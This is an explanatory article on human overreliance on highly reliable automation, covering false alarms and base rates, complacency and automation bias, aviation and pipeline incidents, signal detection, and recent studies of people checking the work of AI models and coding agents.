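# Overreliance on highly reliable automation when its alarms are often false

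## Automation, alarms and the person who monitors both

Automated systems do much of the routine work of flying aircraft, pumping oil and running power stations. A human supervisor, whom researchers call the operator, has to step in when the system fails. Good systems rarely fail, and people are bad at watching closely for rare events, so designers add alarms (or alerts) to draw the operator's attention to possible problems. Overreliance means depending on automation more than its performance warrants. Overreliance on very reliable automation is awkward because operators stop checking the system and come to depend on its alarms, most of which are false.

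At 4:10 p.m. on October 1, 2021, for example, the controllers of an oil pipeline under San Pedro Bay, off Huntington Beach, California, received an alarm from its leak detection system. More alarms followed. According to the *Board Meeting Summary* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the controllers shut the line down and restarted it seven times over 13 hours while trying to work out what was wrong. They shut it down for the last time at 6:04 the next morning, and about two hours later the crew of a contractor's boat saw the oil. Some 588 barrels had escaped. The NTSB (2023) determined that anchors from two container ships had damaged the pipe eight months earlier.

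The control-room staff at first assumed that the alarms were false, Courthouse News reported. Company procedure was to shut down and isolate the line at the first alarm. Doing so would have made the spill much smaller, according to a safety board statement quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for California Shipping Fix After 2021 Oil Spill*. Investigators partly blamed poor training for the delay, so the case doesn't prove that earlier false alarms caused the staff's disbelief. But the controllers could not see the pipe, so they depended on it to stay intact and on an alarm they doubted to warn them if it didn't.

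Alarms are a form of automation. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, distinguished the automation of control, where the pilot monitors the computer, from the automation of monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. An operator can trust either kind too much or too little, and the report's accident summaries include most of these cases. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami, busy with a faulty landing-gear light, left the flying to an autopilot that had disengaged, and the aircraft flew into the ground. An altitude chime had sounded during the descent. In 1976 a crew taking off from Denver felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and abandoned the takeoff at about 150 knots although airspeed and pitch were normal. The warning was false, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two years later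 a captain landed at Rochester, New York, 61 knots too fast, after three alerts from the ground proximity warning system, and overran the runway.

The remaining possibility, that operators trust the system itself too little, is less dramatic. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

### What the numbers on an alarm mean

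Any alarm that is either on or off has four possible outcomes. If there is a problem and the alarm sounds, that is a hit. If there is a problem and it stays silent, that is a miss. An alarm with no problem behind it is a false alarm, and silence with no problem is a correct silence. Suppose a leak detector checks a pipeline 10,000 times, with these (invented) results:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
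|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 9 hits | 90 false alarms | 99 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 9,900 correct silences | 9,901 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases checked in which the problem occurs, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases in which the alarm sounds, here 90 in 9,990, or about 0.9%. The detector also catches nine leaks in ten, and by engineering standards it may be a good one.

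The operator hears only the alarms, which are in the top row. Of those 99 alarms, 90 are false, or about 91%. The other 9% is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. So an engineer who quotes a false-alarm rate under 1% and an operator who complains that nine alarms in ten are false may both be right about the same device. The terms are easy to confuse because weather forecasters use "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that prove false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. For the bottom row, the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct, here 9,900 out of 9,901, or 99.99%. Most of the gap between the PPV and the NPV comes from the low base rate.

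The table counts nuisance alarms as hits because they are technically correct, even though they call for no action. One example is a low-pressure alarm on a pump that the operator has just switched off on purpose. A high PPV therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator has much to do when the alarm sounds. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), names false and nuisance alerts separately in its rule on cockpit alerting and requires designers to minimize the effects of both. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms led to any action by the operator.

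### Two ways to trust an alarm, and how trust goes wrong

Trusting an alarm when it sounds may be separate from trusting it when it stays silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, raised this possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). The 2004 paper uses the example of a cockpit warning of ice in the carburetor, which can stop an engine. A pilot who acts on the warning shows compliance, and a pilot who takes no precautions as long as the warning stays off shows reliance. ("Reliance" here has a narrower meaning than in "overreliance", which covers any excessive dependence on automation.) On Meyer's analysis, a rational pilot's compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that there is ice when the warning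 is on, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no ice when it is off.

Contrary to the theory, false alarms can also reduce people's reliance on a system's all-clear signals. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. In some blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared before each image. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the students' readiness to declare a threat, compared with blocks without cues. Raising the green cue's accuracy (NPV) from 75% to 95% did not change compliance with the red cue, as the theory predicts. But lowering the red cue's accuracy (PPV) from 95% to 75% eliminated reliance. The students stopped giving weight to the green cue, although it was right 90% of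 the time in both conditions.

This result complicates simple accounts of overreliance. If false alarms also make people distrust the alarm's silence, an operator whose alarm is often false should go back to checking the system and become less inattentive. It is hard to say how far the result applies outside the experiment. Half of the images contained the target, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while a pipeline controller may wait years for a real leak. A green light before every image is also more noticeable than a silent alarm.

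Two terms describe excessive trust in automation. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, and so noticing its failures late or not at all. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation without weighing other evidence. The Miami crew fits the description of complacency fairly well. The Denver crew technically fits the definition of automation bias, since the instruments contradicted the stall warning, but they had a fraction of a second to decide, and Wiener and Curry thought they probably had little choice. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, and they still obeyed this one.

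Operators become complacent more easily when a system is opaque, meaning that they can't easily see how it reached its output or what state it is in. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting turn until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman points out that a human copilot flying by hand would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction. He concludes that the fault lies in missing feedback, not in automation itself. He has a point, but the pilots in his examples did have some feedback. In the 747, and in a second case where an autopilot masked a fuel leak, the autopilot was turning the control wheel in front of them. The 747's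 crew could in theory have caught the problem early from the wheel's position. In the fuel-leak case, the captain noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer had reported an odd fuel reading.

### Overtrust and the boy who cried wolf

Concern about overtrust in automation came largely from aviation and process control. Wiener and Curry printed a letter from a flight training manager who had noticed that good first officers, after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, showed a "tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" when they moved to the older Boeing 707. His airline doubled part of their training. Wiener and Curry presented this as an anecdote about attitude. They also guessed that intermediate reliability might be the most dangerous kind, because the automation could look perfect and still fail, but they left the question for others to test.

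Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including monitoring. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. People therefore cannot watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to detect them. She then asked who would notice if the alarm system wasn't working properly. Operators would not, because they do not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

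Bainbridge found no solution without drawbacks. A rare event that someone must notice quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", yet a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until it is out of hand, as happened to the 747 two years later. Raising the failure rate on purpose, to keep operators awake, would only teach them to distrust the system. Frequent alarms do give operators practice in thinking about the process. Operators of the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, lose that practice, so these systems may need the greatest spending on training. Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and the half-hour limit is a strong claim to take from laboratory work. Even so, her reasoning has lasted, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) borrows her approach to criticize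 the field of human factors.

The worry about mistrust came from the study of warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave it a name in his 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He proposed that a false alarm makes a warning less credible, so people respond less to the next one. The cry-wolf effect is when people respond more slowly or less often after experiencing false alarms. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for the decline in response that comes with a large number of alarms, whether they are false or merely call for no action. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing note on public warnings that cites Breznitz, reports that people take less anticipatory action over time for hazards with a high false alarm ratio.

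*Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a later study of imperfect alarms, cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person working with an alarm outperforms a person working alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Wiener and Curry had already seen pilots ignore some cockpit alarms because of false alarms. But an alarm that is often false can still save lives. Wiener and Curry also reported that crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since the ground proximity warning system became mandatory in 1974, even though pilots often denounced it for its frequent false alarms.

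In the same 1980 report, Wiener and Curry asked when operators treat an alarm as their primary device rather than as a backup, a question that connects the two worries. A pilot who habitually watches the altimeter can reasonably be skeptical of an altitude alert, but that skepticism is much more dangerous without the habit.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, put both bodies of work into one scheme. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, which depends on trust, workload and risk and varies considerably between people. Misuse is overreliance, seen in monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. They traced many of these alarms to designers who trade off false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. Abuse occurs when designers and managers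 automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint, and Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

The scheme made it natural to ask about both errors in the same control room, but as a classification it does not establish whether misuse of one device makes disuse of another more likely or more harmful. A stronger claim is that the two are causally linked. When a system almost never fails, its operator checks it less and relies on the alarm to catch failures. Because failures are rare, most alarms are false, and the operator learns to respond to them slowly or not at all. When the system does fail, the operator is not watching it and doubts the alarm.

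## Why people check a system less when it rarely fails

For years, the belief that good automation makes operators inattentive rested on accidents and on anecdotes like the one about the L-1011 first officers. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that such inattention affects performance. In a flight simulation on a PC, 40 participants kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel supply by hand. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

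The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant through four 30-minute sessions, at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes. The switching group caught 82% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while the constant groups caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was to monitor the routine caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed.

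These results don't quite show that people check a system less because it rarely fails. The constant groups included people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so the routine's consistency seems to have reduced their checking more than its quality did. Parasuraman and Riley later listed consistency alongside reliability among the things that affect monitoring. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which is not rare by aviation standards. The second experiment is only a weak challenge to Bainbridge's view that people can watch a quiet source for only about half an hour, because each session lasted about that long and the source wasn't very quiet.

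In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by testing people with automation that failed only once in a session. People were worse at noticing the failure when they had several complex tasks than when they had a simple monitoring task, and worse when it came late in the session than when it came early. Because a single failure yields only one hit or miss per person, such experiments need many participants to measure anything precisely.

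### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a Berlin psychologist, later explained such findings by how people divide their attention. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The operator has more to attend to than one person can manage. A neglected manual task soon goes visibly wrong, while a neglected automated task usually looks fine.
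2. The operator skips a check of the automation, and nothing bad happens. Skipping the next one seems a little safer.
3. Attention moves to the manual tasks, where it makes an immediate difference. This continues for as long as the operator notices no failure.
4. The automation fails while the operator is attending to something else, and the operator notices late or not at all.

When operators notice a failure, they resume some of their checking. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair name for reduced checking, since the word suggests idleness and the operator in this account may be working very hard.

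The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in both groups, in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The last conclusion may be too strong, because there is some evidence that people who have seen an aid fail during training check it more carefully.

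Much of that evidence comes from a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator can verify most diagnoses by clicking open two to four readings, each visible for 10 seconds, so researchers can count how many of the necessary readings each person opened. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes two earlier studies with this simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. This tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

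Manzey and colleagues found in their experiments that a failure changed people's behavior more than a run of successes did. They also concluded that incomplete checking does not explain every error. Some people seem to see contradictory readings and discount them, and others look at the readings without taking them in. A log of which gauges an operator opened would therefore overstate how much the operator had checked.

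However, noticing a failure doesn't always make people cautious again. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Students did not use the system less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

Outside the laboratory, the best support for the attentional account comes from pilots' incident reports. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992. Pilots in these incidents lost track of the situation mainly because they failed to monitor, and they failed to monitor most often because another task distracted them. Jones and Endsley counted "over-reliance on automation" as a separate and less frequent reason, but on Parasuraman and Manzey's account the two are hard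 to separate, since pilots may let another task distract them because the autopilot has always worked. The reports are also voluntary, and it is easier for a pilot to report being busy than to report having assumed that everything was fine.

### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this account, which is that checking a reliable system only rarely can be right. An operator with several instruments to watch should look most often at the ones that change or fail most often. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable instrument goes wrong, so a missed failure doesn't show that the operator was complacent. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard of correct checking and evidence that the operator fell short of it.

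A small example with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that checking a system costs $5 of the operator's time, and that a failure costs $10,000 for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. With λ failures per hour, the total cost per hour is

5/T + λ × 10,000 × T/2.

The first term is the cost of checking, and the second is the expected damage from undetected failures. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2 × 5 / (10,000 × λ)).

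| | One failure per 1,000 hours | One failure per 100,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average delay in noticing a failure | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average damage per failure | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost per hour | $10 | $1 |

When the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the ideal operator checks it a tenth as often. This keeps total costs lowest, even though each failure then does ten times the damage and an accident investigator might well call the operator complacent. An operator who checked the more reliable system only every 40 hours would be complacent by this standard, because the total cost would be about $2.13 an hour instead of $1. An investigator could not tell from a single accident which of the two operators was on duty.

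One objection is that the ideal operator in the example knows the failure rate, while real operators have to guess it. A record without failures also seems like stronger evidence of reliability than it is. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333 hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence, by statisticians' "rule of three"). Someone who assumes one failure in 100,000 hours when the true rate is one in 1,000 will check every 10 hours and pay $50.50 an hour, about five times the minimum.

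Another reply is that average reliability was about the same for the constant and switching groups in the 1993 experiment, so it can't explain why the switching group caught so many more failures. Half of the reliability levels in the constant groups were high and half were low, and the switching group spent half its time at each. This reply is fairly persuasive, though a system whose reliability keeps changing gives a sensible person an extra reason to check.

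Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to settle the matter by calculating the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways a participant could divide attention in a flight simulation, then compares the strategy with the lowest penalty to what people did in an earlier experiment. In this model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In the example above, the best strategy changes with reliability, so the answer depends a good deal on how the penalties are set. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than people in the other conditions, which supports the idea of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded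 that the data did not fit complacency as the explanation for poor monitoring.

The life-support simulation offers a simpler standard, which is whether a person has opened the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. This standard ignores the effort of opening them. A participant who has other tasks and whose aid has always been right might reasonably decide that checking isn't worth four clicks.

So the experiments show that people check some automation less and miss failures as a result, but they don't firmly establish that people check less than they should. That distinction matters more for assigning blame than for designing the system, because even an operator who rationally checks every 10 hours needs an alarm. A good alarm also makes it rational to check less often. If it catches nine failures in ten, and the operator always acts on it, the best interval in the example grows from 10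 hours to about 32. An operator who keeps to that longer interval but no longer believes the alarm has neither frequent checks nor a trusted alarm to reveal failures.

### Is complacency an explanation?

In a related criticism, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency, like several other popular ideas in human factors research, is a "folk" concept, an everyday label that only seems to explain anything. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that the pilot missed something, complacency cannot explain why the pilot missed it.

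Some definitions of complacency are open to the criticism. According to Gawron, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' incident reports in the United States, defines complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful because they assume without good reason that all is well. This definition combines an attitude, a behavior and a mistaken belief, and an investigator can usually observe only the behavior.

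Attempts to measure the attitude separately have had mixed results. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire on people's potential for complacency, including an item on whether automatic teller machines save time. Gawron describes a 2001 NASA study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates completed it. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring an automated system for failures, as the theory predicts. But they were also worse at the manual tracking task, and they should have been better at it if complacent people move their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. High scorers also reported more boredom and more everyday lapses of attention (the correlation with lapses was 0.71), so the questionnaire may mostly identify people who are easily distracted.

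The usual defense of a vague concept like complacency is that it can still be useful. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, acknowledge that states such as trust, vigilance and boredom are controversial and hard to define precisely or measure directly, but say engineers have found them useful for designing and testing systems. That seems right for complacency if it means only a measurable shortfall in checking. The term then describes what the operator did, and things like workload and past experience have to explain why. But measuring a shortfall requires a standard for how much the operator should check, which brings back Moray and Inagaki's objection.

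### What opacity adds

There are three plausible reasons why weak monitoring should be more dangerous when the system is opaque.

Checking takes more effort when a system is opaque. A pilot can compare an autopilot's altitude with the altimeter at a glance, but verifying a complicated diagnosis may mean repeating most of the work. In the cost example, the best interval between checks grows with the square root of the effort each check takes, so a check that takes four times as much effort should happen half as often. Manzey and colleagues predicted before their first experiment that people's failure to verify would depend on how much effort verification took.

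Opacity also makes errors look like normal behavior. The autopilot in Norman's 747 held the aircraft steady while an engine lost power, so the flight initially looked normal. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) gives a newer example. Shin gave four AI models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, more dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models did in 53%. When a model omitted it, a reader would have received a competent report on the nodule, with no sign that anything was missing. Shin suggests that a model's omissions and an overseer's complacency could compound each other, but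 the study did not test this because it had no human overseers.

When checks can miss errors like these, the ideal operator should check more often. If the system in the earlier example fails once in 100,000 hours and each check has only an even chance of revealing a failure, the operator should check about every 6 hours instead of every 10, because a failure may survive several checks. The effort of checking an opaque system has the opposite effect, favoring fewer checks. This calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of revealing the failure. If an error looks normal every time, repeating the same check won't reveal it, and the operator needs a different kind of check.

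Finally, opacity makes it hard to predict where a system will fail. Someone who knows that an autopilot struggles in icing conditions can trust it in clear weather and watch it closely in cloud. An operator without that knowledge must check everything equally or guess when to check. An overall reliability figure doesn't help much, since it doesn't show where the failures occur.

All three arguments are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that opacity leads people to check a system less. A direct test would keep the system's reliability the same, vary how much of its workings operators could see, and measure how often they checked it. The studies here mostly vary something else. The life-support simulation hides its readings behind clicks in every condition with an aid, and Shin tested models rather than people.

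### More automation and worse recovery

Other experiments have tested what happens as automation takes over more of a job. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. It ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from gathering information to analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It then calculated the correlation, which can range from −1 to +1, between these ranks and people's performance.

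More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). It was also associated with somewhat poorer awareness of what was going on (−0.29, from 11), although four of those 11 experiments found no effect and two found the opposite. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

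Performance after a breakdown seemed to drop most when systems went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured that performance. The method was also coarse, because it recorded whether each difference was statistically significant but not how large it was. In most of the experiments, the participants were students.

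In the meta-analysis, the number of tasks that participants had to do at once made no apparent difference, which is surprising if competition between tasks causes complacency. The quality of the display, the closest the meta-analysis came to testing opacity, also made no apparent difference. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were so few experiments. Most of the trade-off concerns how well people take over after an obvious breakdown, which is a different skill from noticing one that isn't obvious.

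Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such results to predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that researchers should derive principles by studying complex systems directly. In 2020 they reported that the expected trade-off did not appear when professional operators worked in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. Nuclear operators work in trained crews with strict procedures, so they may be unusually well protected. But they resemble the people the theory is supposed to describe much more than students at a PC do.

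Other comparisons also give mixed results. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found the target and the pilot decided whether to fire than when automation was complete. Manzey and colleagues found incomplete checking and automation bias whatever the degree of automation, although only the most automated aid left people worse at taking over. They also describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people spent *more* time checking an aid's diagnoses when it repaired faults by itself unless the operator vetoed the repair. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret, but people may check more carefully when an aid will act unless they object.

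*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers using these systems were less aware of the situation than in manual driving if they did something unrelated to driving at the same time. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do so than adaptive cruise control, which still requires them to attend to the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partially automated cars as mixed. Some studies recorded many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, and others did not.

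### People checking the work of AI

Recent writers have the same worries about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer," leaving people who supervise agents least prepared for the rare and difficult cases in which supervision matters most. This is essentially Bainbridge's argument, and like hers it is based on other people's research.

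Experiments have begun to measure parts of overreliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgment should be most useful. Participants who saw the model's suggestions before answering adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but far from reliably. Adopting wrong suggestions did limited harm because the questions were hard. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who adopted it.

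A study of programmers comes closer to supervising an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. One described how good results changed their habits: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it." Both were recalling their own attention, which people don't report very reliably.

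The researchers then gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect and passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. People readily noticed the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

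People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and people who missed one spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that the others would have caught it with five more minutes of checking. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

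Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that a failure restores checking only briefly and that a single success can undo the effect. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and there was no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks. If people check less after one correct result from such an unreliable agent, they may well check even less with one that is nearly always right, but the researchers did not test this.

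## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

When an alarm sounds, an operator who seldom checks the system has to judge how likely a real problem is. That depends on how often the system fails as well as on how good the alarm is. In the earlier leak-detector example, about 91% of the alarms were false. A short formula shows how that share changes as failures become rarer.

Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate (the share of real problems for which the alarm sounds) and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, pN contain a problem, and the alarm sounds in pHN of them. The other (1 − p)N cases contain no problem, and the alarm sounds in (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

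PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of problems (H = 0.99) and sounds in only 1% of problem-free cases (F = 0.01). In a million cases it would produce these results:

| Base rate | Problems | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | about 1 in 11 |
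| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1 in 102 |

The alarm has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all cases are problem-free at every base rate, but true alarms become a hundred times rarer. To make half of the alarms true again in the last row, F would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 1% to about 0.0099%. Raising the hit rate barely helps, because even an alarm that caught every problem would be right only once in 101 alarms.

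The rows could also describe one alarm attached to three systems, each more reliable than the last. Making a system more reliable therefore makes its alarm less believable, unless the alarm improves too. Sometimes it does, because engineers who replace a worn pump may also eliminate the odd readings that caused false alarms. The operator of the most reliable system has much less reason to believe any particular alarm than the operator in the first row, but is better off in most other ways. That operator hears about half as many alarms, and the alarm misses one problem per million cases instead of 100.

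An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful. In the last row, an alarm raises the chance of a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102, about 98 times as high. Whether that justifies a response depends on how much harm the problem would do and how much effort it takes to check.

### Collisions, intruders and explosives

Researchers made this argument about several kinds of alarm in the 1990s. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied it to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They calculated that, because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings might be true, even with the cheap, reliable radars and accurate detection algorithms already available.

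*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the best-known version of this argument for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be true. Raising the false-alarm rate reduces the share of true alarms much more. At a seemingly low rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

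Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. He assumed his figures for records and intrusions, and he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later analysis, notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

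A base rate also depends on what counts as a case. In the example, Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events, of which two were intrusions. If he had counted whole days instead, every case would have contained an intrusion. For an alarm that runs continuously, counting the true and false alarms an operator receives in a week is often simpler, since their ratio doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the time.

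*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the most extreme case, a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that American aviation officials once considered. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. According to a 1989 estimate, in normal use it would give five million false alarms for every true one. This implies that about one bag in 95 million contained a bomb. At that base rate, a detector with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still give about 100 false alarms for each bomb it found.

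### Why an alarm makes errors at all

Designers can reduce false alarms by making an alarm harder to set off, but then it misses more problems. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to human perception and judgment.

A leak detector might compare how much oil enters a pipeline with how much comes out the other end. The difference is rarely exactly zero, even in a sound pipe, because meters are imprecise and oil expands and contracts with temperature. On a graph of many readings, sound pipes produce a hump around zero, and leaking pipes produce another hump further to the right. Where the humps overlap, a reading could come from either kind of pipe, so any rule for sorting these readings will make some mistakes.

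The alarm's sensitivity is its ability to tell the two kinds of pipe apart, and it is higher when the humps overlap less. If both humps are bell curves of the same width, researchers measure sensitivity by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations. The threshold is the reading at which the alarm sounds. Better meters increase sensitivity and can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

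Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton designed several alarm systems for an experiment with a simulated mining drill (*A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, 2014). The systems had the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.32) but different thresholds. One caught 85% of real events and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. Another caught 67% and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. If one case in 1,000 were a real event, about 1 in 119 of the first system's alarms would be true, compared with about 1 in 46 for the second. The stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be true, but the system misses a third of real events, and nearly all its alarms would still be false.

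The alarm in the first table is much more sensitive, with a d′ of about 4.65, but has the same problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed that warnings often have a low PPV even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a certain reading is L times as likely to come from a leaking pipe as from a sound one. L is the likelihood ratio, and after such a reading the odds of a leak are L × p/(1 − p). Sounding the alarm is worthwhile if these odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, because the expected cost of silence is then greater. So the alarm should sound when

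L > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

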